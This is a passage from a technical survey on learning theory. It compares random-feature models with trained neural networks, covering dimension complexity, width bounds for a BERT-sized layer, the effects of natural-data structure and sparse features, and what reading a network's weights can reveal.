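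Patel (2026) answered the question for statistical queries in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. Each target function in the class takes m³ binary inputs, divided into m known blocks of m² inputs. Each block has a rule that requires some of its inputs to be 1 and others to be 0, and the target is true if at least one block satisfies its rule. A theorem of Razborov and Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of the class is at least 2^(cm) for a constant c > 0.

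Patel's algorithm looks for a rule in one block at a time. If the target is true on about half of the inputs, at least one of the m rules must hold on at least about 1/(3m) of them. That rule alone predicts the target slightly better than a coin toss, and an existing algorithm can find one nearly as good. Boosting, a standard method for combining weak predictors, then reduces the error to 1%. The whole procedure uses about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, with logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is far below 2^(cm) for large m, so a class can be much easier to learn than to represent with fixed features.

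Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved the corresponding result for a neural network on the same class. The network has one hidden layer, with J ReLU neurons for each block. A neuron receives the m² inputs of its block together with their negations, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs equal 1. Its initial weights are very small Gaussian numbers, while its initial bias is uniform between −2m² and 2m². Training proceeds as follows:

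1. The algorithm takes one batch of examples and adds fresh random noise to every neuron's bias for every example. It then moves each hidden weight and bias by 1 up or down, according to the sign of its gradient, or leaves it alone if the gradient is zero. The noise affects only this calculation.
2. It freezes the hidden layer and trains the readout by stochastic gradient descent on new examples.

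For any target error ε below 1/4 and any input distribution, the network's expected error is at most ε. The number of parameters times the number of examples, which determines the running time, is at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))). Within a time budget R, the network can therefore learn a class whose dimension complexity is at least R^Ω((log R)^(1/3)), which exceeds any fixed power of R once R is large enough. This means the answer to Feldman and colleagues' question is no.

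Barzilai's theorem applies only to extremely wide networks. Its formula for the width contains a constant C₀, which must be at least 16 for one step of the proof. Even with m = 2, an error near 1/4 and C₀ = 16, the formula gives more than 10^12,000 neurons per block. Smaller networks may also work. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent can achieve a similar separation without the added noise.

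### Exact representation and approximation

Dimension complexity counts the features needed for exact representation, which can be far more than approximation needs. *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives an extreme example in terms of sign rank, which is the same quantity for a table listing every function's value on every input. It constructs tables whose sign rank is exponential in d, although 2d + 1 dimensions are enough if the representation may make a limited share of errors.

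*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) proves an approximate result that seems to support the opposite conclusion from Barzilai's. If mini-batch gradient descent learns a class under every input distribution, and a target is drawn at random from that class, then with probability 99% some weighted sum of random features approximates the target. The number of features is at most polynomial in the number of training steps and parameters. The distribution of the features may depend on the distribution from which the target is drawn.

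The two theorems are compatible because Barzilai's lower bound is for representing every target exactly, while Karchmer and Malach's result is for approximating most targets. The later steps of Karchmer and Malach's proof start from statistical-query algorithms, so those steps appear to apply to Patel's class too. If so, random features could approximate most functions in that class using resources polynomial in those Patel's algorithm uses, and Barzilai's separation doesn't imply that random features are nearly useless on it.

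### What the initial weights do in Barzilai's network

The proof also shows what survives from initialization inside a neuron that has learned something. In the first training step, the noise determines which examples switch a neuron on. A few neurons happen to be on for a small group of positive examples and off for all the others. The step raises such a neuron's weight by 1 for every input that equals 1 in at least one example of the group. Let Z be the set of remaining inputs, those that are 0 throughout the group. Lemma 6 states that the neuron then computes

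ReLU(b̄ − q(x) + w₀·x),

where q(x) is the number of inputs in Z that equal 1, w₀ holds the initial weights, and b̄ is the initial bias plus the constant m² + 1.

After training, the neuron acts as a counter, with its initial bias as the threshold. Neurons with different biases switch off at different counts, so the readout can combine them to test whether q(x) is at most some cutoff r. From Lemma 6 alone, only the biases seem useful, and the initial weights seem to be a small disturbance, since the proof uses only neurons for which |w₀·x| is at most 1/16, while the count changes in whole steps.

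The rest of the proof contradicts the second half of that reading. Section 5.2 of Barzilai's paper shows that the construction needs more than the count. The set Z includes every input whose activation would violate the block's rule, but it can also include harmless inputs, so a low count doesn't establish that the block satisfies its rule. The proof multiplies the test q(x) ≤ r by a polynomial that equals 1 when the input violates no part of the rule and is close to 0 when it violates between 1 and r parts.

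In Section 5.3, this polynomial comes from the initial weights. Barzilai shows that a suitable average of the random features ReLU(w₀·x) equals it exactly, then recovers those features from the counters by combining neurons with different thresholds. An example with a cutoff of r = 1 shows how this works. Four idealized neurons share the same Z and w₀, with b̄ equal to 0, −1/2, 1 and 1/2 and readout weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, respectively. The table shows their combined output for two values of w₀·x.

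| Count q(x) | w₀·x = 0.05 | w₀·x = 0.02 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting one group of four from another cancels the part that depends only on the count and leaves the difference between their random features. The counter passes this difference at counts of 0 and 1 and blocks it at higher counts. In the real network no two neurons share the same w₀, so the proof averages over a very large number of neurons, with readout weights that depend on each neuron's initial weights and average to zero.

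With this readout, zeroing the initial weights would make the count-dependent parts cancel and remove nearly all of the useful output, so the network would classify almost every input as false. Redrawing the initial weights would have the same effect on average, because the readout weights would no longer match the new values. Yet with m = 10, ε = 0.1 and C₀ = 16, the initial weights have a typical size of only about 0.00014, compared with 1 for the weights that training has raised.

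These consequences for zeroing and redrawing are inferences from the proof, and Barzilai doesn't test them. The proof shows that a good readout of this kind exists and that training finds a readout with nearly as low a loss. The trained readout could be a different one, and it might make less use of the initial weights.

In this construction, the width the random features need still grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial they represent, which is about √r. The learned counters keep that degree low by blocking counts above the cutoff r. Without them, the polynomial would have to work for counts up to m², and its degree would be about m. The exponent in the width would then be at least of order m, like the exponent in the lower bound on dimension complexity. If the cutoff were very low, the counters would have to block nearly all counts, and finding suitable sets Z would require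 an exponent of about m². Barzilai sets r near m^(4/3), which balances the two requirements and reduces the exponent to about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

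## What the bounds say at the width of a real layer

Barzilai's guarantee holds only for networks far wider than any that exist. We can check whether the lower bounds rule anything out for a layer of ordinary size by considering one with d = 768 inputs and N = 3,072 ReLU neurons, the dimensions of a feedforward layer in BERT-base. In this example, all the neurons keep random weight vectors of length 1, the inputs are isotropic, and training adjusts only the readout. In a Transformer, the second feedforward matrix acts as the readout, computing 768 weighted sums of the same 3,072 features. The bounds apply to each sum separately.

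Proposition 4.1, the bound for linear features, does not apply to a layer of this size, because it covers at most d/2 = 384 features and the layer has 3,072.

### The exponential bound

For a single ReLU neuron as the target, Theorem 4.1 of Yehudai and Shamir states that any readout with a mean squared error of at most 1/50 has

N·max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d)/(200d⁴).

With d = 768, the denominator is about 7 × 10¹³, so the right-hand side exceeds 1 only if c₃ is above about 0.0415. The paper proves that a suitable c₃ exists but gives no value for it. The proof derives it from another unspecified constant, the one in the bound on the correlations between stripes, and reduces it along the way. The result depends enormously on this missing number:

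| c₃ | Minimum for N times the largest readout weight | Minimum for the largest readout weight when N = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.0415 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 680 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁶ |

An ordinary readout easily meets the requirement in the first three rows, but no usable readout could meet it in the last. The theorem also applies only above some dimension c₁, and the paper again gives no value for it, so the theorem may not cover 768 inputs.

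A large minimum can be uninformative because the target neuron's output is so large. Its weight vector has length d³, which is about 453 million here. With a bias of zero, its output has a root mean square of about 320 million, compared with 0.71 for a random neuron in the layer. For the weighted sum to match the target's size, N·max|uᵢ| must therefore be at least about 453 million. The theorem gives a stronger bound only if c₃ is above about 0.067.

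Neurons in real layers have much shorter weight vectors. In Remark 4.2, Yehudai and Shamir state that for a target weight vector of length αd, the bound applies only to errors below α/(50d²). A vector of length 1 has α = 1/d, so the limit is 1/(50d³), or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The remark gives this as a root-mean-square error, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Even if the limit was meant as a mean squared error, like the 1/50 in the theorem, it would be less than a ten-billionth of the neuron's mean square of 1/2.

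For such a target, the minimum for N·max|uᵢ| is about exp(c₃d)/(144d), which exceeds 1 once c₃ is above about 0.015. But that minimum applies only to readouts that are almost perfectly accurate. For a neuron of length 1 and an error of, for example, 1%, the theorem places no constraint on the readout, however large c₃ is.

### Which part of a target the layer can fit

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) asked in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* how much of a given target random features can fit. They draw inputs uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimensions is much like drawing them from a standard Gaussian, and they draw weight vectors uniformly from the sphere of radius 1. On the sphere, any target with a finite mean square splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. These parts are uncorrelated, so their mean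 squares add up to that of the whole target.

If N lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ, the best readout reproduces the target's parts of degree up to ℓ and none of the rest, so the error is the mean square of the higher-degree parts. As the layer widens, the error falls in steps, one near each power of d. This holds for any target fixed before the features are drawn, not only for the worst case.

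The reason is that, with 768 inputs, the linear functions form a space of 768 dimensions, while the quadratic functions form one of 295,295. A random neuron's response also has a quadratic part, but that part points in a random direction in the larger space, so its squared correlation with any given quadratic function averages only 1/295,295.

Large readout weights don't make up for these weak correlations, because they also amplify unwanted output. Each neuron's quadratic part consists almost entirely of such output, and it doesn't cancel across neurons because, with so few neurons in so large a space, their quadratic parts are nearly uncorrelated. The proof by Ghorbani and colleagues limits the captured share of a quadratic target to about 2N/D, where N is the number of neurons and D is the number of dimensions in that space. This is about 2% for the example layer. The linear parts differ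 because 3,072 of them share only 768 dimensions, so the readout can combine them into any linear function while much of the unwanted output averages out.

The layer's width is about d^1.21, between d and d², so by this theorem it fits only the constant and linear parts of a target. To fit the quadratic part, it would need well over d² = 589,824 neurons, which is 192 times its actual width.

The theorem describes a limit in which d grows without bound, so it's only a guide at d = 768. The part that guarantees a good linear fit also requires N/d to grow without limit, whereas here N/d is 4. Misiakiewicz and Montanari discuss fixed ratios, where the nonlinear part of the activation behaves like noise in the features. In a ReLU neuron's response, the linear part has a variance of 0.25 and the nonlinear part 0.091, a ratio of 2.75. Treating the nonlinear part as independent noise, the best readout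 misses a share of a linear target equal to the average of

1/(1 + 2.75s²)

over the singular values s of the weight matrix. These lie between 1 and 3, and the average comes to about 10%. The layer therefore reproduces roughly 90% of a linear function's mean square, not all of it.

The error terms in the proof are also large at this size. For a target that is itself a ReLU neuron, they are about 15% of the target's variance, so the theorem doesn't determine exactly how much the layer captures.

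Simulations suggest that the limit is already a good description in smaller dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues used between 20 and 100 inputs and a quadratic target, the sum of squares of half the inputs minus that of the other half. Random features with a readout fitted by least squares did no better than a constant. They used ReLUs shifted by 0.5 because a plain ReLU is a linear function plus an even one, and so has no cubic part or any other odd part above degree 1. (The paper states at one point that the even coefficients vanish, but its own formula shows that it's the odd ones from degree 3 upwards.)

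In another simulation, the target was a sum of cubic functions of the individual inputs, and each neuron's random weight vector lay along one of the input axes. This time a trained readout did much better than a constant prediction. The weights were still random, but their distribution suited the target, so this is not a random-feature model as the theorem defines it.

Lazy training, in which the weights inside the neurons move slightly, also raises the limit. It gives the layer Nd, or about 2.4 million, adjustable weights instead of 3,072. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the linear approximation to such a network can fit polynomials one degree higher than random features can, so a lazily trained layer of this size can fit quadratic functions but not cubic ones. The two models have the same limits when compared at the same number of adjustable weights rather than neurons.

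All of this assumes unlimited data. With n training examples, the smaller of n and N determines the degree, according to Misiakiewicz and Montanari. Widening the layer to several million neurons would therefore not help it learn the quadratic part from 100,000 examples.

### A count with no hidden constants

The counting argument from Barron's proof gives an exact limit at any size. For D mutually uncorrelated functions, the shares of mean square that N fixed features capture add up to at most N. Each dimension of the space that the readout can reach adds at most 1 to that total, because the squared correlations of one function with a set of uncorrelated functions cannot add up to more than its own mean square. Therefore

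average share captured ≤ N/D.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) proves this for any features, random or designed, that don't depend on which function is the target.

For quadratic functions on the sphere, D = (d + 2)(d − 1)/2, which is 295,295 for the example layer. There are 295,296 products of two inputs, including squares, and one drops out because the squares add up to a constant. The layer can therefore capture at most 3,072/295,295, or about 1%, of a quadratic function's mean square on average. To capture half on average, it would need at least 147,648 neurons, about 48 times its width.

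The same change from no limit to almost complete failure occurs with other inputs. On the cube used by Hsu and colleagues, there are 768 waves of the form sin(πxᵢ), and the count places no limit on how well 3,072 features can fit them. But there are 294,528 waves of the form sin(π(xᵢ + xⱼ)) with i ≠ j, and the features capture at most 1% of them on average. If each input is 1 or −1, there are just as many products of two different inputs, and the limit is again 1%.

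A kernel method needs at least the same number of training examples, 265,076, to guarantee an expected error of 10% on every product of two inputs. Hsu notes that this holds even if the learner chooses all the inputs, as long as it does so before seeing any labels. Other algorithms that choose their inputs this way can learn such products from a number of examples that grows only like a power of log d.

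### Averages and particular targets

The 1% figure is an average over targets, and the features can capture much more of some quadratic functions. For example, suppose the target is (w₁·x)² − 1, where w₁ is the weight vector of one of the layer's neurons. Under the same noise approximation as before, the 3,072 features capture about two-thirds of this target. That neuron supplies most of the quadratic response, and the others help cancel the linear part of its output.

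For a target fixed before the weights are drawn, symmetry rules out this kind of advantage on average. The inputs and the random weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so rotating the target doesn't change the expected share captured. The average over rotated targets therefore equals the average over random draws for a single target. For any quadratic function without a constant part, the expected share is at most 1%. Hsu and colleagues use a similar symmetry to turn their count into a bound for one explicit function.

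A network's other layers may have come to rely on a function because these particular neurons happen to produce it well. Neither the average over targets nor the average over draws covers such a function.

The count is also sensitive to small correlations between the target functions. To account for them, Hsu multiplies N/D by 1 plus the square root of the sum of all the squared correlations, counting each pair twice. If every pair among 295,295 functions had a correlation of 0.001, this factor would be about 296, and the bound would be vacuous. A variant in *The merged-staircase property* (2022) instead uses the operator norm of the correlation matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. In this example, the norm is also about 296 if all the correlations are positive, but only about 2 if their signs are random, which raises the limit from 1% to about 2%. Applying the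 count to a real layer therefore requires finding functions that are nearly uncorrelated on its inputs, and there may be far fewer of them if the inputs have a lower effective dimension.

### What the layer captures of a ReLU neuron

A random-feature layer can fail to fit a target and still capture most of its variance. For example, the neuron max(0, w\*·x), with w\* of length 1, no bias and Gaussian inputs, has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Its linear part, (w\*·x)/2, has a variance of 1/4, and its quadratic part, a multiple of (w\*·x)² − 1, has a variance of 1/(4π), or about 0.080. The table compares the neuron's variance at each degree with the limits for the example layer.

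| Degree | Number of uncorrelated functions | Largest average share the layer can capture | Share of the neuron's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | no limit | 73.3% |
| 2 | 295,295 | 1% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 75.8 million | 0.004% | 0% |
| 4 | 14.6 billion | 0.00002% | 1.9% |

The linear part alone accounts for about 73% of the neuron's variance, and the quadratic part brings the total to about 97%. Because of rotational symmetry, the average variance the layer captures is the sum of separate contributions from each degree, so even with a perfect linear fit, the layer can be expected to capture at most about 74%. The 10% loss in the linear part estimated above lowers this to about 66%, whereas a single trained neuron captures all of the variance.

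These percentages stay the same if the weight vector has length d³, as in Theorem 4.1. But the mean squared error is then about 2 × 10¹⁶, far above the theorem's threshold of 1/50.

The missing variance may not matter to the layers that follow. The neuron's constant and linear parts together are

0.399 + (w\*·x)/2,

which exceeds 0.399 exactly when the neuron is on. A later neuron could use this approximation to tell whether the original neuron is on without ever making a mistake, even though the squared error is about 27% of the variance.

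As in the earlier linear example, trained features could account for exactly the variance that the random ones miss, here 34%. Deleting the trained features would then leave an error of 34% of the variance, while deleting the random features would leave 66%, so the random features would contribute more than the trained ones.

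## What changes when the inputs look like natural data

The limits on the layer of 3,072 neurons all assumed that its 768 inputs vary equally in every direction, which is rarely true of natural data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so most of the variation between photographs lies along relatively few directions. A sentence mentions only a few of the many things that a language model can represent. Random features can do more with both kinds of input, so a limit that assumes equal variation can stop applying even when the weights stay the same.

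### Why isotropic inputs are the hard case

A random neuron has no preferred direction, so each direction of the input contributes to w·x in proportion to its share of the total variance. With 768 isotropic inputs, every share is 1/768. The neuron's response to a product of two directions is proportional to the product of their shares, 1/768², and each further degree divides the response by another 768. This is why the width in the degree bound grows in powers of the dimension.

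Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, extend this reasoning to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. They study kernels with no preferred direction, which include those that wide layers of random neurons approximate. The more strongly such a kernel responds to a function, the fewer examples it needs to learn it. For a polynomial that uses principal direction i to the power αᵢ, the strength of the response is approximately

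λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …,

where γᵢ is the variance along direction i, ℓ is the sum of the powers, and c_ℓ depends on the kernel and the typical length of the inputs. Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases. It also let them predict how the error of kernel methods falls with more data on three image collections, including ImageNet.

Suppose that 20 of the 768 directions share 95% of the variance equally, and the other 748 are minor. Ignoring the constants c_ℓ, a kernel then responds about 34 times as strongly to a product of two main directions as to a single minor direction. But it responds about 380 times more weakly to a product of two minor directions than it would with isotropic inputs. Uneven variance therefore makes targets that depend on the main directions easier to learn and other targets harder.

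### The spiked covariates model

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, had already worked out a simple case, the spiked covariates model. ("Covariates" is a statistician's word for inputs.) Of the d input directions, d₀ carry the signal and have standard deviation r. The rest are noise with standard deviation 1. The target depends only on the signal directions, and r is called the signal-to-noise ratio of the covariates. The dimension that sets the cost is no longer d but the effective dimension

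d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Fitting the degree-ℓ parts of the target then takes well over d_eff^ℓ random features, rather than well over d^ℓ. Kernel methods likewise need well over d_eff^ℓ training examples.

The formula follows from each signal direction's share of the variance. The total variance is about d₀r² + d, so each signal direction accounts for about 1/(d₀ + d/r²) of it, which is within a factor of two of 1/d_eff. A trained network can turn its neurons towards the signal directions, and the upper bound on its approximation error depends on d₀ but not on r.

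Ghorbani and colleagues simulated the model with d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and a target of degree 4. The table shows what their formula gives for three of the settings.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Random features needed for quadratic functions, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 64 or more | 16 | 256 |

In the simulations, the error curves of random-feature models at different values of r nearly coincided when width was measured relative to the effective dimension. Trained networks had lower errors that depended much less on r. When Ghorbani and colleagues measured test error instead of approximation error, they found that the trained networks also got somewhat worse as r fell, but they did not explain why.

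### Images with added noise

They then tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing, each with 784 pixels. The trained network had 4,096 hidden neurons and the random-feature model had 321,126, which gave them about the same number of trainable parameters. On the original images, the trained network, the random-feature model and kernel methods all had similar accuracy.

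Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of both the training and test images, which made the inputs more nearly isotropic. Accuracy fell for every method, but much faster for random features and kernels than for the trained network. In another experiment, they replaced the coarse structure of the images with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance. The inputs still varied mainly along the same directions, but those directions no longer carried information about the label. Kernel methods again lost accuracy faster than trained networks, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

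These benchmarks are small by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for the gap between methods today. Random features can also do poorly on natural images. Frankle and colleagues got very poor accuracy on ImageNet when they trained only the output layer of a random network.

Later work suggests that the structure of the data also guides learning in networks whose features change during training. Karkada and colleagues found that these networks learned polynomials of images from CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, in the order their kernel formula predicts. The matching order doesn't imply that the networks and kernel methods need the same number of examples. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) analyses kernel methods on inputs whose variances follow a power law, and finds that the effective dimension is finite when the inputs are strongly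 anisotropic.

### The same layer with an effective dimension of 20

Suppose the inputs to the example layer vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the other 748. There are 1,771 independent polynomials of degree up to 3 in 20 variables, so the counting argument no longer prevents 3,072 random neurons from fitting all of them. When the inputs varied equally in all 768 directions, the same argument limited the layer to about 1% of a quadratic function on average.

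Degree 4 adds 8,855 polynomials. The layer has 3,072 dimensions, so it can capture at most 35% of each of these polynomials on average. If it also fits every lower-degree polynomial perfectly, that uses 1,771 dimensions and lowers the limit to 15%.

A count can allow a fit without proving that one exists. On Gaussian inputs, ReLU neurons without biases can't capture any of the cubic function x₁x₂x₃, however many are used, because their responses have no cubic part. The theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues also suggests less than the count allows. It suggests a good fit only up to degree 2, because the width of 3,072 lies between 20² = 400 and 20³ = 8,000, but it was derived for very large dimensions and is a rough guide at dimension 20.

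Even where a fit exists, it may be unstable. If every neuron has a bias of 0.5, cubic functions account for about 0.9% of its variance, split among 1,540 functions. Producing one of them takes readout weights at least about 80 times as large overall as a linear function of the same size would, and these weights magnify any error in the features by the same factor. In a real layer, the other 748 directions always vary a little, which adds an unwanted term to every neuron.

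### Measuring effective dimension inside a network

A researcher can measure the effective dimension of a layer's inputs by recording the input vectors over a dataset, subtracting their mean, and computing the variance along each principal direction. Subtracting the mean removes a constant component that only gives each neuron a fixed random bias. The total variance divided by the largest variance is a natural estimate of the effective dimension, because in the spiked model this ratio is about d₀ + d/r².

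Other common measures of effective dimension can give very different values. In an invented example, one of 768 directions has half of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. The total variance divided by the largest is 2. The participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, is about 4. But it takes 615 directions to account for 90% of the variance. Random neurons can easily compute functions of the strong direction, but each weak direction has only 1/1,534 of the variance. A product of two weak directions is therefore as hard as it would be with 1,534 isotropic inputs. So the effective dimension means little unless we also know which directions the target uses.

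The result also depends on the dataset. A sample of 500 inputs can't show variation in more than 499 directions. In Zhong and Andreas's fully trained Transformers, a few directions held far more of the variance on the needle task than on modular addition, though the two measurements come from different layers.

Mixing topics can make the estimate misleading, because the covariance shows how much each direction varies but not which directions are active together. Suppose that text on each of ten topics varies in its own 20 directions, perpendicular to those of the other topics. The effective dimension is 20 on one topic and 200 on a mixture of all ten. A dimension of 200 implies 20,100 quadratic functions, far more than the layer can fit. But the product of an input's components along directions from two different topics is always zero, so only 2,100 of those functions matter.

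### Features that are on or off

An input is sparse if only a few of its many features are active at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a random layer whose inputs are m on-off features, with at most s on at a time. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs.

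The layer has Gaussian weights, ReLU neurons and no biases. Hänni and colleagues prove that, with very high probability, about 1/ε² neurons are enough for every AND to have a linear readout within ε of the correct value on every allowed input. This count treats s as a constant and leaves out only powers of log m, so it hardly grows with the number of features.

Their readout for a given pair uses only the signs of the two features' weights. It gives a neuron a weight of +η if the two signs agree and −η if they differ. There are two cases:

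- If either feature is off, the sign of its weight is unrelated to the neuron's output, so the positive and negative terms cancel on average.
- If both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The ReLU outputs are then larger on average where the signs agree, and η scales the difference to 1.

A direct calculation with this readout gives the typical error, meaning its standard deviation, for one AND.

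| Features on at once | Typical error with 3,072 neurons | Neurons for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 72,000 |

The total number of features affects the largest error but not the typical one. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairwise ANDs, and the largest of their errors on a single input is about six times the typical error. The number of active features matters more, because the width needed grows roughly with its square.

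Hänni and colleagues extend the result to superposition, in which a vector stores more features than it has dimensions because the features lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A random layer can still represent the ANDs if the overlaps between directions are small and all the inputs have about the same length.

They also point out that if random weights make every AND readable, an interpretability researcher may find a feature with a linear probe (a readout trained on a network's activations) even though the network never uses it.

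### Why the quadratic bound still holds

This result and the counting argument both hold for the same layer on the same inputs. They seem to conflict because an AND is a quadratic function of its inputs.

With 768 features and exactly three, chosen at random, on at a time, the counting argument implies that 3,072 fixed features can capture at most about 1.3% of an AND's mean square on average, after adjusting for the small correlations between ANDs. But any given AND is on for only about one input in 100,000, so its mean square is about 0.00001, which is also the mean squared error of always answering zero. The random layer's readout has a typical error of 0.13 and a mean squared error of 0.017. By mean squared error, the measure used in the lower bounds, the readout is therefore about 1,700 times worse than always answering zero.

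The readout is useful because an error of 0.13 is small compared with the gap between 0 and 1, so a later neuron with a suitable threshold can separate the two. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.5 gives false alarms on about seven inputs in 100,000, which is more often than the AND is actually on. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces false alarms to about five in a billion but misses about 3% of the cases where the AND is on. Squared error barely reflects this usefulness because it averages over mostly empty inputs.

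The required dimension also depends on exactly how success is defined. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers threshold units that read ANDs directly from a vector that stores m features in random Gaussian directions. It compares requiring the expected number of wrong outputs to vanish with requiring all outputs to be almost certainly correct at once. The first condition is stricter because the units share features, so a rare bad draw can cause many errors together. The required dimension also changes with whether the threshold is tuned or set halfway between the two answers. With a million features, ten of them active, the paper's formulas give about 2,580 dimensions under the most demanding combination and 1,370 under the least. These figures are rough because the formulas describe the limit of many active features.

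### Whether trained networks compute this way

A proof that random layers can represent ANDs doesn't show that trained networks compute them that way. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at once. Hänni and colleagues had designed a network for this task by hand, with each neuron connected to only a small random subset of the inputs. In the trained networks, however, each neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, apparently assigned at random, and every neuron contributed to every output.

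The learned circuit was close to an ordinary random layer. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. With ten or more inputs on, the networks used cruder solutions instead. Some roughly added the two inputs together, while others left the first layer at its initial values and relied only on the readout, which made them random-feature models.

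Researchers disagree about a related toy model in which a network with 50 neurons has to compute 100 sparse ReLU functions. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the network trained on squared error mainly exploits a term that mixes the features together. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network trained on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, instead gave each feature its own sparse pattern of neurons. Networks with hand-designed patterns of the same kind had only 1.1 to 1.2 times its loss. The choice of error measure therefore affects both what training finds and what the bounds rule out.

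All these models assume sparse features. Hänni and colleagues say it's unclear what fraction of features in real networks are sparse, and that some features may take more than two values.

### Separating whole classes

Classification can also be accurate despite large squared errors, because each output only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. Liu and Yang (2026) prove in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that two random ReLU layers followed by a linear readout can separate two entire classes of inputs, even when no flat boundary separates them in the original space. This is a random-feature model because both layers stay random and only the readout depends on the classes.

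Each class must consist of finitely many convex pieces, with a gap between any two pieces from opposite classes. The directions that lead from a piece of one class to a piece of the other together form a cone, and the theorem also requires that this cone not contain a complete straight line.

The sufficient width of each layer depends on the Gaussian width of the cone, which measures how many directions the cone spreads into. The Gaussian width is the average, over random Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g·z among the cone's unit vectors z. It is 0 for a single direction and about √r for all directions in r dimensions. With the other properties of the classes fixed, the sufficient layer width grows with the square of the Gaussian width, and so at most in proportion to the dimension.

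Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If a layer has too few neurons, it can map two inputs from opposite classes to the same features, so no later layer can separate them. For one family of cone-shaped classes in r dimensions, each layer needs at least 3r/8 neurons to succeed with 75% probability. With 768 dimensions, that is 288 neurons, so the bound does not restrict a layer of 3,072.

The formulas for sufficient width contain very large constants. Liu and Yang tested four flattened ellipsoids, arranged so that those at opposite corners belong to the same class. If the unspecified constant in their theorem is 1, the formula for the second layer gives more than 10²¹ neurons for a 95% chance of success. In the experiments, between 12 and 256 neurons were enough.

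The experiments also varied the cone's dimension and its squared Gaussian width separately. Increasing the dimension from 32 to 512 while keeping the squared Gaussian width near 0.5 left the selected widths unchanged at 16 and 24 neurons. Increasing the squared Gaussian width from 0.05 to 3 with the dimension fixed raised the selected widths from 8 to 56 neurons and from 12 to 256.

The condition on cones matters for classes that extend to infinity. Liu and Yang describe a half-infinite strip of one class between two parallel strips of the other. Two neurons with chosen weights can separate the classes, but random networks of any finite depth and width almost surely fail. Far along the strips, the random network becomes linear, so its features at a point in the middle strip are the average of those at the matching points on either side. For bounded classes with a gap between them, earlier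 results show that one sufficiently wide random ReLU layer is enough to separate them.

### When random weights become weak again

The advantages of natural data disappear when the inputs or the target use many directions at once. If the example layer's inputs vary equally in k directions, the counting argument begins to limit how well the layer can fit quartic functions at k = 16, cubic functions at k = 26 and quadratic functions at k = 78. Noise spread across all directions raises k, as it did for the clothing images, and so does any earlier layer that equalizes the variances of its outputs.

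Sparse features lose their advantage when more of them are on at once. With ten on, the typical error for an AND in a layer of 3,072 random neurons is 0.48, almost half the distance between the two possible answers.

The target can cause the same difficulty even when the inputs are simple. With 20 directions there are about 20 million independent polynomials of degree 10, so 3,072 random features capture at most 0.015% of such a polynomial on average. A function that depends on small variations along minor directions can be hard even at degree 2. If a trained network computes such functions, its leftover random weights can't produce them through a linear readout alone. Those weights may still contribute to a computation in which trained weights select the directions.

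## What may be concluded when reading a network from its weights

If trained weights select the directions in which random weights are useful, nobody can tell what a network does by looking at the random weights alone. Zhong and Andreas argue more broadly from their random Transformers that, because even random layers can carry out structured algorithms, attempts to understand a network by inspecting its parameters instead of its behaviour on natural data "may be fundamentally limited".

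### Reading a part and reading the whole

The experiments support the narrower claim that the limit applies to reading a block of weights in isolation, and much less to reading the whole network. The frozen layers in the modular addition network come from the same distribution as those in the network that checks parentheses, and both were fixed before training began, so nothing in them identifies the task. But the embeddings and unembedding are also weights, and they do identify it. In the modular addition network, the circle of numbers is visible in the embedding table without running the network. There are only 199², or 39,601, pairs of numbers to add, so a reader who has all the weights can compute the network's answer for every pair.

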